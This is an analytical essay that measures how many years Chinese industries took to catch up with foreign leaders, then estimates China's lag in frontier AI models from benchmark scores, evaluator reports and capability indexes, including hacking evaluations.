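| Generation 8 glass | 2006 | BOE, 2011 | 5 |
| Generation 10.5 glass | 2017 | BOE, 2017 | 0 |

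Chinese engineers completed the country's first large digital telephone switch in 1991. Huawei, which had started by reselling imported switches, soon made its own. In December 2009 the Nordic operator TeliaSonera opened the world's first two 4G networks, with equipment from Sweden's Ericsson in Stockholm and from Huawei in Oslo. Counting from 1991, parity took 18 years. Huawei passed Ericsson in revenue in 2012, after 21 years, and took the lead in mobile networks alone around 2017.

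In telecoms, product quality caught up before market share did, whereas in solar cells market share came first by 15 years. Phone companies keep network equipment for a long time and are slow to change suppliers, so a firm can match the best product well before it sells the most. Huawei also gained from its rivals' troubles. ITIF counts the North American companies Lucent and Nortel among those that fell from dominance "astoundingly fast".

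In displays, the Beijing company BOE bought the LCD business of South Korea's Hyundai in 2003 and opened its own factory two years later. BOE opened the first factory for generation 10.5 glass at the end of 2017, and China became the largest producer of LCDs at about the same time. Counting from the 2003 purchase, catching up took about 14 years by glass size and 15 by share of production. Counting from an earlier, smaller Chinese line, which opened in the late 1990s and failed commercially, would add about five years.

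These dates are less secure than the telecoms ones. Sharp of Japan had opened a generation 10 factory in 2009, with sheets only slightly smaller than BOE's. If the two sizes count as one generation, BOE was eight years behind Sharp, not first. KEIT's experts still listed South Korea as the leader in LCD panels in 2023, a year after Samsung stopped making them. LCDs are also no longer the best displays. China passed South Korea by value across all flat displays in 2021, but Korean firms still earn more than Chinese ones from the newer OLED panels, whose pixels produce their own light.

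### Combustion-engine cars

The Chinese government required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with local firms in return for market access. Volkswagen formed one in 1984. Some thirty years later, domestic brands were still losing ground to foreign ones, according to Tham.

Judged by market share alone, the Chinese car industry succeeded in 2009, when China became the largest maker of passenger cars. Judged by exports, it succeeded in 2023, when China passed Japan, or in 2024, when it passed the European Union, according to IEA's *What Next for the Global Car Industry?* (2025). Only about a quarter of the cars China exported in 2024 were electric. The remaining 3.8 million or so were conventional cars, about as many as the EU exported. But nearly a million Chinese cars of all kinds went to Russia that year, after other foreign carmakers had stopped selling there.

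The technical evidence is mixed. Suppliers based in Europe, Japan, South Korea and North America still dominate the world market for parts specific to combustion cars, and Japanese carmakers sell two-thirds of all cars in Southeast Asia. But a small combustion SUV costs over 30% less to make in China than in advanced economies, and Pekingnology's *How Local China Built the EV Boom* argues that Chinese firms have rapidly closed the technological gap in combustion cars too since the mid-2010s. After 42 years, catch-up in combustion cars seems unfinished, but closer to complete than its reputation suggests.

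Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) measured how much Chinese carmakers learned from their joint ventures in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*. They used quality ratings for nearly all car models sold in China from 2001 to 2014. When a foreign partner was strong in fuel economy, for instance, its Chinese partner's own models improved more in fuel economy than in other respects. This effect accounted for 8.3% of the quality gains of those models.

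That is a small share for an industry's central policy, but the comparison is with Chinese firms that had no foreign partner. Bai and colleagues found that knowledge also reached those firms through workers hired from the ventures and through shared suppliers. The 8.3% therefore measures the extra benefit of owning part of a venture, not everything China learned from foreign carmakers.

Independent imitation seems to have worked better than relying on foreign partners. *Why not greater catch-up by Chinese firms?* (Xiao, Tylecote and Liu, 2013) cites earlier research in which Chinese carmakers that relied on foreign partners stayed reliant on them. In the same research, Geely and Chery, which took foreign designs apart and bought technologies separately, rapidly grew stronger. A firm that receives a complete design can make a modern car quickly, but it gets little practice in designing cars.

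### Jet engines

No Chinese jet engine powers an airliner in scheduled service, so China's share of the airliner engine market is zero. The CJ-1000A, which is meant to replace the C919's imported LEAP engines, first ran on the ground in 2018 and was still in development in 2026. The LEAP, a comparable Western engine family, entered service in 2016, so the lag by launch date is at least ten years.

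The catch-up time depends heavily on the starting date. China set up a company to develop airliner engines in 2009, which gives a minimum of 17 years. But engineers in Shanghai had already built and tested a copy of an American engine in the 1970s for the Y-10, an earlier Chinese airliner that the government later abandoned. Counting from that attempt gives a minimum of about fifty years.

China has done better with military engines. Most new Chinese fighters now fly with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. But air forces can accept engines that burn too much fuel and need overhauls too often for airline use.

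### The dates side by side

The next table combines these industries with those dated earlier. Where an unfinished industry has several possible starting dates, the table uses a late one, so it understates how long that industry has taken. For pharmaceuticals, it covers cancer drugs, starting with China's first EGFR blocker in 2011. For ships, it covers liquefied natural gas carriers, starting with the first delivery by a Chinese yard in 2008. "More than" marks a minimum time.

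| Industry | Start | Largest share (years taken) | Product parity (years taken) | Evidence on parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trains | 2003 | 2017 or earlier (at most 14) | 2017 (14) | Speed in regular service |
| LCD panels | 2003 | about 2018 (15) | 2017 (14) | Largest glass sheets |
| Electric cars | 2008 | about 2015 (7) | 2023 (15) | Volkswagen's use of Chinese technology |
| Telecoms equipment | 1991 | 2012 (21) | 2009 (18) | One of the first two 4G networks |
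| Lithium-ion batteries | 1995 | 2017 or earlier (at most 22) | 2024 (29) | Korean expert survey |
| Solar cells | about 1985 | 2007 (22) | 2022 (37) | Efficiency record |
| DRAM memory chips | 2019 | not yet | not yet (more than 7) | Three years behind at DDR5 |
| New cancer drugs | 2011 | not yet | not yet (more than 15) | First in one drug class so far |
| Jet engines for airliners | 2009 | not yet | not yet (more than 17) | None in service |
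| Single-aisle airliners | 2008 | not yet | not yet (more than 18) | Imported engines |
| Gas carriers (ships) | 2008 | not yet | not yet (more than 18) | Buyers pay more for Korean ships |
| Logic chips | 2001 | not yet | not yet (more than 25) | No 5 nm process |
| Combustion-engine cars | 1984 | 2009 (25), including foreign brands | not yet (more than 42) | Foreign lead in engine parts |

Market share usually comes before parity. The gap was 15 years in solar cells, 8 in electric cars and at least 7 in batteries. In telecoms, parity came three years before market share, and in LCDs the two are too close to separate. In combustion cars, 17 years have passed since the industry gained the largest share, and it has not yet reached parity. Measures of domestic content and export sophistication probably move even earlier, as the electronics exports of the 1990s suggest, but they aren't available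 for each industry in a form that would fit the table.

First launches come at different points in the catch-up process. BYD's plug-in hybrid came in the year of entry, the first new class of cancer drug came 13 years after entry, and the sodium battery came almost 30 years after. A first launch shows that a firm can do one new thing, which may happen long before or long after it is good at the rest of its work.

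The six successful industries took 7 to 22 years to reach the largest share and 14 to 37 years to reach parity. Part of this variation reflects real differences between industries, and part comes from comparing a speed record with a survey of experts.

### Why an average of the successes misleads

The six industries that reached parity took 21 years on average. This average leaves out every industry that is still behind, and slow industries are the most likely to be still behind. We therefore can't conclude from it that a Chinese industry takes about two decades to reach the frontier, or that one 15 years into catching up is nearly there.

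Averaging only the industries that caught up introduces selection bias, which makes catch-up look faster and more certain than it is. The average leaves out industries that haven't caught up, so it implies a 100% chance of success. Industries that started recently make the bias worse, because they can be included only if they caught up quickly. DRAM, which started in 2019, would have had to catch up within seven years to be included today. The same problem shortened Bruegel's estimates of how long patented ideas take to spread.

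Academic studies of catch-up have the same selection problem. Guo and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, found by searching for terms such as "catch-up" and "latecomer", to learn what makes catch-up succeed. Government support was one of the six factors they identified. But Chinese combustion cars had government support for decades without catching up, so finding it in many successes doesn't show that it causes success.

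Including the unfinished industries at their minimum times doesn't correct the average. The mean over all 13 industries is still about 21 years, because this calculation treats each unfinished industry as if it would catch up immediately.

Statisticians have a better method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 and which medical researchers use to estimate survival. For each length of time at which some industry caught up, it asks how many industries had been followed for at least that long and were still behind just before. The fraction of them that stayed behind is then multiplied by the fractions from all earlier steps:

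share still behind = previous share × (1 − number catching up ÷ number followed and still behind)

An unfinished industry counts in the denominator up to its minimum time and then drops out. The calculation therefore uses the fact that the industry had not caught up by then and requires no guess about when it will.

DRAM drops out at seven years, before any industry has caught up, which leaves 12. The rest of the calculation for product parity is short enough to do by hand:

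| Years since start | Followed and still behind | Catching up | Share still behind afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 2 (trains, LCDs) | 10/12 = 83% |
| 15 | 10 | 1 (electric cars) | 83% × 9/10 = 75% |
| 18 | 7 | 1 (telecoms) | 75% × 6/7 = 64% |
| 29 | 3 | 1 (batteries) | 64% × 2/3 = 43% |
| 37 | 2 | 1 (solar cells) | 43% × 1/2 = 21% |

The number followed falls from ten to seven between the second and third rows because electric cars had caught up and because cancer drugs and jet engines reached their minimum times. (An industry whose minimum equals a catch-up time still counts in that row, as airliners and gas carriers do at 18 years.)

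The estimated median catch-up time is 29 years, when the share of industries still behind first drops below half. The median for the six successes alone is 16.5 years. Twenty years after the start, four of the six successes (67%) had caught up, but the survival estimate of the share caught up, which includes unfinished industries, is 36%. That estimate never reaches 100% because combustion cars are still behind after 42 years.

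These numbers are fragile. If the Korean experts are wrong about batteries and China has not yet caught up, the median rises from 29 years to 37. It also rises to 37 if we count from the copied jet engine of the 1970s, the first flight of the Y-10 in 1980 and China's first passenger car in 1958. Replacing DRAM with flash memory, where YMTC came within a year of the leaders three years after its first 64-layer chips, does not change the median but lowers the average of the successes from 21 years to under 19.

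Even if every date were right, 13 industries would be too few for a precise estimate. The usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 7% to 64% for the chance of catching up within 20 years. That formula assumes a random sample, but these industries are famous successes or famous disappointments, so the ratio of six to seven reflects which ones people write about. The sample also leaves out industries that Chinese firms tried and quietly gave up.

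The 13 industries are also not independent. Electric cars depend on batteries, and China has not caught up in airliners largely because it has not caught up in aircraft engines. The method also assumes that an industry still behind today has the same prospects as others had at the same age. That is doubtful for logic chips, because Chinese chipmakers cannot buy machines that earlier latecomers could. It is also doubtful for combustion cars, where Chinese firms may never catch up because they would rather invest in electric ones.

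A better sample would come from a list drawn up before the results were known, such as the ten target industries of Made in China 2025. Researchers could define a product and a test of parity for each industry, then follow all ten whether or not they caught up.

### Fast-changing technologies

There are too few cases to do more than check whether explanations for the spread obviously conflict with them. The economist Keun Lee, Malerba's co-author, argues that latecomers do best in technologies that change quickly. He measures this speed by the age of the patents that new patents cite. Where inventors cite mostly recent patents, old knowledge loses its value fast, so newcomers have less to learn and experience protects the leaders less.

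Xiao and colleagues argue the opposite, that catching up is harder in a fast-moving industry because the frontier keeps advancing, fewer of the important patents have expired, and rivals have had less time to invent ways around them. They were trying to explain why Chinese catch-up in high technology had been so limited by 2013.

Neither argument fits the whole table. As Lee would expect, China caught up in 14 to 18 years in telecoms equipment and LCDs, where technology changed quickly, and is still behind in jet engines and combustion cars, which are old technologies. But logic chips change as fast as any of these technologies, and China has not caught up after 25 years. High-speed trains change slowly, yet they tied for the shortest catch-up time. Xiao and colleagues explain logic chips better than Lee does, but they do worse on batteries and electric cars, which China mastered after they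 wrote.

Predictability may matter more than speed. Guo and colleagues report that Mu and Lee attributed China's catch-up in telephone switches to a predictable path of development and to technology that built relatively little on earlier versions. A follower that knows what the next generation will look like can start work on it early, as Huawei could with published mobile standards.

### Windows opened by a change of technology

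When a new technology replaces an old one, some of the leaders' experience becomes useless and everyone has to start again. Lee and Malerba call this a window of opportunity. Cars are the best test of it in the table, because the country, the buyers and many of the firms are the same for combustion and electric cars. China has not reached parity in combustion cars after more than 42 years, but it took 15 years to do so in electric cars.

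The IEA's car-industry report supports this explanation. It finds that electric cars are different enough from combustion cars to let new manufacturers in. BYD, for example, started out making batteries rather than engines. By mid-2026, carmakers that focus on combustion models had about 98% of combustion sales but only about 55% of electric sales (IEA, 2026).

Trucks offer a second test inside China. The five largest makers of conventional trucks have nearly 90% of the country's overall truck market but less than half of its electric truck sales. Firms that had never made a combustion truck took almost 30% of electric sales. So the change of technology hurt established Chinese firms as well as foreign ones. The theory predicts this result, which is hard to explain by state support for Chinese companies in general.

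A window alone doesn't explain why Chinese firms caught up, because American and European firms had the same opening. Tesla used it, but several Western makers of electric trucks went bankrupt. China also had the largest home market and, for batteries, protection from Korean and Japanese suppliers. Industries can also catch up fast without a new technology. Japanese carmakers went from 6.5% of American car sales in 1971 to more than 20% in 1980 with ordinary petrol cars, after higher oil prices made buyers want smaller cars. High-speed trains had no comparable window.

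### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing and can't fully write down. Jet engines are the usual example. Their turbine blades work in gas hotter than the metal's melting point, and makers learn how to cast and cool them over decades of tests and failures. A rival can buy an engine, measure every part and still not know how to make the blades last.

This would explain why China has not yet caught up in jet engines and gas carriers, and why its industries so often reach parity years after gaining the largest share. But batteries also need a great deal of it. Making a cell in Europe costs 70% more than making one in China, and the IEA attributes about half of that difference to manufacturing efficiency and automation, which factories improve with practice. Before 2018, the United States and China had made about the same total number of car batteries, at similar prices.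 By 2024, China had made over six times as many as the United States, and its battery packs were more than 20% cheaper.

Tacit knowledge therefore seems to delay latecomers without stopping them, and once they have it, it protects them too. But nobody measures tacit knowledge directly, which weakens the explanation. If the only evidence that an industry depends on tacit knowledge is that outsiders take a long time to learn the industry, tacit knowledge can't also explain why they take so long.

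### Blocked inputs

Progress in Chinese logic chips stalled when the next step required a machine that China could not buy. Most of the industries that succeeded faced no such obstacle. Chinese LCD makers bought equipment and glass from Japanese, Korean and American suppliers, solar firms started with imported production lines, and train makers received blueprints and training from foreign manufacturers.

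Blocking knowledge seems to have a different effect from blocking machines. Foreign governments restricted the transfer of telecoms technology to China, and Xiao and colleagues cite research suggesting that this helped Huawei and ZTE. Chinese firms could not rely on a foreign partner, so the ones that imitated independently won the home market and then succeeded abroad. Television makers could license what they needed, and most were still uncompetitive when that research appeared in 2005, though TCL and Hisense have since become two of the largest in the world. But Huawei could still buy foreign chips in those years, so it lacked only the designs.

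No industry in the table has reached parity while it lacked access to a machine or part it could not replace. That fits the explanation, but the evidence comes mainly from logic chips, and the ban affecting them is recent enough that Chinese engineers may yet find a way around it. Combustion cars don't fit the explanation, because Chinese firms could buy the machines, the parts and often the complete design, yet they have taken longer than firms in any other industry in the table.

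## Estimating China's AI lag from model test scores

Frontier AI would be another unfinished case in that comparison, because American companies have made every model that has led the Epoch index since 2023. But China's current lag is easier to measure in AI than in jet engines, because developers release new models every few weeks and researchers can give them all the same tests. Estimates made in 2026 still range from about one month to about a year, mostly because researchers used different tests and because some looked backwards and others forwards.

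### Putting every model on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI models, such as science problems or software bugs to fix. One benchmark is not enough to measure a lag because it covers only a narrow skill. Soon the best models also solve nearly all of it, and their scores no longer show which is better. Harder benchmarks then replace it, so a model from 2024 may have no tests in common with one from 2026.

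Item response theory gets around this by estimating the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Psychologists developed it for exams taken by people. In its simplest version:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. These estimates make it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

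The method's main weakness is that it gives each model a single score. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score in between, which describes neither skill well.

To find the lag, a researcher plots each model's ability against its release date and keeps only the models that beat every earlier model from their own country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two countries' records. Since progress comes in jumps, a Chinese model's score usually falls between two American ones. The American model just above it came out later, so it gives a shorter lag than the one just below. The researcher can also fit a straight line through the American models and find when the line reaches the Chinese score. This smooths out the jumps but hides any sudden change of pace.

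### CAISI's estimate of eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, uses this method. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of V4 Pro (CAISI 2026), a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier. V4 Pro is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers it learned in training, so CAISI could run the model on computers it controlled.

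V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day earlier, scored 1,260. Every 200 points on this scale roughly triple the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, putting it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI found that the Chinese frontier had usually trailed by about that much. DeepSeek's own test results implied a much shorter lag, because V4 Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only around two months old.

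The Epoch index supports CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro. In Epoch AI's scores of September 2026, V4 Pro has 149.2 points, between OpenAI's o3-pro of June 2025 and GPT-5, which gives a lag of 8.5 to 10.4 months. But Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released four days before V4 Pro, scores higher, with 151.0 points and a lag of 5.0 to 6.4 months. CAISI had called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so its estimate may describe DeepSeek's lag better than China's.

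Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a newer Chinese model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2 in June, so the lag was six months. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most.

Some of the fall from eight months to six could come from a change in the tests. The July evaluation dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had scored badly. On the eight benchmarks used for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than V4 Pro on average, and most of that came from one hacking test. Still, most of the improvement was probably real, because GLM-5.2 is 2.8 points above V4 Pro on the Epoch index, compared with a gap of 3.3 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

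### Working out a lag from Epoch's scores

Epoch AI estimates that China's AI lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch publishes the models' scores and release dates, so anyone can repeat the calculation for a single model.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking on 25 July 2025. It scored 145.3 on an earlier version of the index. The closest American models were OpenAI's o4-mini, with 144.9, and o3, with 146.8. OpenAI released both on 16 April 2025, so the lag was 3.3 months by either comparison.

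OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. Counting from the announcement makes the lag 7.1 months, more than twice the lag counted from o3's release. The announcement date is better evidence of when OpenAI's researchers could build the model, provided that they later released the same one. The release date shows when customers could use it, and is the fairer choice here because Alibaba's date is also a release date. The same problem arises in choosing between chip companies' announcement and mass production dates.

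Uncertainty in the scores affects the estimated lag just as much. By September 2026 Epoch AI had revised Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score to 144.8, with a 90% interval from 142.7 to 147.6. At the bottom of that range, Alibaba's model would only match the level OpenAI's o1 reached in December 2024, a lag of seven months. At the top, it would be slightly ahead of o3-pro, the best American model available in July 2025. Allowing for errors in the American scores would widen the range of possible lags further.

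A series of models gives a steadier estimate. The next table shows the same calculation, using the September 2026 scores, for Chinese models that were the country's best when they were released.

| Chinese model | Released | Epoch score | American models just below and above | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini | 3.3–3.8 |
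| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0–6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

China fell further behind in the second half of 2025 and then recovered part of the lost ground. Whether it is catching up depends on the starting point of the comparison. From Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 16 points a year, compared with 14 for the American frontier, and at those rates China would catch up around 2029. If the comparison starts at Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the Chinese score rose by only 13 points a year, and China would never catch up.

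Some of these lags are shorter than Epoch's minimum of four months, probably because Epoch measured something slightly different. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4. If those are Epoch's shortest and longest lags, Epoch counted how long China took to match each American model, which is a forward-looking lag. Small revisions to the scores can change such a lag by months. In the September scores, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4, and the first listed Chinese model to pass GPT-4 is one Alibaba released in September 2024, which would make the longest lag 18 months instead of 14.

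### Kimi K3 on two indexes

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 started a new argument about whether China had caught up. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

scaling01 calculated the model's lag on the Epoch index and on a second index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models:

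| Calculation | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| Lag from the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Lag from fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| China overtakes the United States | late 2027 | never, on current trends |
| Forward-looking lag | not calculated | 9 to 11 months |

The Epoch column used a preliminary score of 155.5. Epoch's later figure of 157.3 lies between the same two American models, so the first row still holds.

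The forward-looking lag is measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but gave only to selected cyber defenders. scaling01 estimated that it would score 161 on the Epoch index. The trend of the best Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a margin of error that runs from about nine to 14 months. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai are steeper and reach 161 in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement.

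In the invented industry, the forward-looking lag was shorter than the backward-looking one because the follower moved faster than the leader had. For AI, the forward-looking lag is longer because the fitted Chinese trend is slower than the American one, and because Mythos Preview's estimated score was about 2.5 points above that of the best public model on the day Anthropic announced it. The one-month and 11-month estimates for Kimi K3 differ both in the index they use and in whether they measure the lag backward or forward.

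### Why the choice of tests matters so much

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index by hand. According to scaling01, 58% of the weight goes to short coding problems and to agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. These weights make the index a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness, but they favour the skills that Chinese developers have worked on most visibly. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates good models from bad ones, so a model gains little from easy tests that its rivals also pass.

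Moonshot's 35 benchmarks were even more selective. Two-thirds tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or work with very long documents. The lag of its model, Kimi K3, varied widely by subject. Kimi K3 was ahead of every American model at designing web pages and level with the best at writing code for AI chips, but in research-level mathematics it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

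CAISI's scores for V4 Pro show the same unevenness:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79% | 74% |
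| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Translating programs into another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The last three tests account for most of the eight-month lag. CAISI (2025) earlier measured GPT-5 at 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% on GPQA and 92% on both SMT and OTIS-AIME. V4 Pro beat it on all four, although CAISI may have changed the test conditions between the two evaluations. Since the two models came out about equal overall, GPT-5 must have done better on some of the other tests.

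CAISI also gives each of its five subjects equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning that V4 Pro took, so it counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. This weighting is defensible because the mathematics tests no longer distinguished the best models, but a lag estimated mainly from science and mathematics would have been much shorter.

Two of the three difficult tests use questions that developers can't freely look up. PortBench's questions are secret, and only a few outside organisations may have seen those in ARC-AGI-2. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises a model's score without making the model more capable. GLM-5.2's scores are consistent with this. It scored 75% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, close to the 79% that Opus 4.6 had scored in May, but only 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

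Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the largest difference in the table is on CTF-Archive, which is public. The hacking challenges and PortBench both require long chains of actions in which one mistake can spoil the result. Chinese models may be weaker at such work, in which case their low scores reflect a real lag.

### Percentage gaps

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, reported that Chinese models were about 15% behind in early 2026, 9% in May, 6% in June and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The June figure comes from ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the others come from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford's 2.7% gap was for March, when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was somewhere between 9% and 15%.

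The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Across all nine of CAISI's benchmarks, V4 Pro's average score was 17% below GPT-5.5's. Across the first six in the table, it was 4% below. Both comparisons use the same two models in the same month, so a change in the mix of tests could by itself produce a fall like the one from 15% to 3%.

Scores also can't exceed 100%, so the best models' scores bunch together near the top. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro were 460 points apart on CAISI's scale. With that gap, the follower gets 7% of questions right when the leader gets half right. On easier questions, the follower scores 88% when the leader scores 99%, and 97% when the leader scores 99.8%. The gap as a share of the leader's score shrinks from 87% to under 3%, although neither model has changed.

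By the formula for lags, a 3% gap corresponds to a lag of about five weeks if the leader's score rises by 30% a year and nearly four months if it rises by 10%. The longer figure is more plausible on benchmarks where the leaders have almost reached 100%, because their scores can barely rise further. Bloomberg Intelligence's series is reasonable evidence that Chinese models improved on the tests it follows, but it can't show how many months behind the leaders they are.

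### Unreleased American models

All these estimates use models that outsiders can test. Counting the models that American companies haven't released usually doesn't lengthen China's backward-looking lag at first. Kimi K3 scored below several models that were already on sale, so adding Mythos Preview to the American side leaves its lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Unreleased models start to matter when a Chinese model reaches their level, because the lag then depends on which date is chosen for when American companies reached it.

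The estimate of China's lag depends on which date counts as the US reaching the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees had access to the model from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. By Epoch AI's scores, the first public model at that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. If Z.ai reaches that level on 31 December 2026, as scaling01 projects, the lag would be 10.2 months from the employees' first access, 8.8 from the announcement and 8.3 from the release of GPT-5.5 Pro.

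Chinese developers also finish their models before releasing them, so a fair comparison has to adjust both sides:

lag in development = lag between releases + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Only the difference between the two delays changes the result. scaling01 suggests that American companies' more thorough safety tests could add about a month, which would raise Kimi K3's lag from five months to six. The adjustment grows if American companies hold back their best models for longer, as scaling01 suspected they were doing in July 2026 because of legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities. Outsiders rarely know either delay, so they can check only the release-based figure.

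### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is not neutral. The Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first such evaluation in September 2025 and quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Outsiders can't check PortBench because its questions are secret. CAISI could also have chosen subjects in which it already knew American models were strong.

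A more technical objection is that CAISI's tests may understate what Chinese models can do. CAISI runs the models with its own agent software and limits how many tokens, or pieces of text, they can process. A limit hurts models that need to reason at greater length. Some users think Kimi K3 is one of these models and that it ran out of tokens in an official hacking test before showing all it could do.

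CAISI addressed part of this in its evaluation. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, gave every model the same limits and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check that the model was running properly. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the mathematics scores by 5–10%.

Choosing tests in advance doesn't prevent a biased choice. Better evidence against bias is that Epoch, which is independent of the government, gets longer lags for the same models. V4 Pro was eight months behind according to CAISI and 8.5 to 10.4 months behind on the Epoch index. GLM-5.2 was six months behind according to CAISI and 6.9 to 8.3 on the Epoch index. The published numbers therefore give no sign that CAISI exaggerated China's lag for political reasons.

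CAISI's capability tests also use American models with some safeguards switched off, so the models don't refuse dangerous tasks. This is the right choice for measuring what each country can build, but it overstates the American lead in what an ordinary customer can get a model to do, particularly in hacking.

### The shorter lag in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses its own tests of hacking ability to compare open-weight models with closed ones. Both open-weight models in its latest comparison were Chinese. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the open-weight models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

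On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, the same lag CAISI found in hacking. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse in the simulation than a model released seven months earlier, so its lag there was outside the reported range. UK AISI acknowledges it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

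Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, it scored 32.2% against an American average of 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). It never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts, while the American models did so in about 20.

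These results don't include a lag in months, but CAISI's July scores give a minimum. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.5's 41% on ExploitBench, so it had not yet reached the American level of April and was at least three months behind. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% on this benchmark in one report and 24% in the other. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is also uncertain, since it comes from ExploitBench alone.

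Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. They say Mythos Preview was the first model with this ability. Anthropic sells competing models, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

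A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that people could no longer assume a six-month American lead in areas such as hacking. The dates narrowly support this, since August was four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five to six months after its employees first used it. The four-month lags that CAISI and UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 are better evidence because they come from a wider set of tests.

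### The position in December 2026

CAISI's most recent estimate of overall capability is still the six-month lag it gave for GLM-5.2, because its assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 dealt with hacking. Epoch's September scores give a lag of about five months for Kimi K3. The newer evidence is more limited and harder to convert into a lag.

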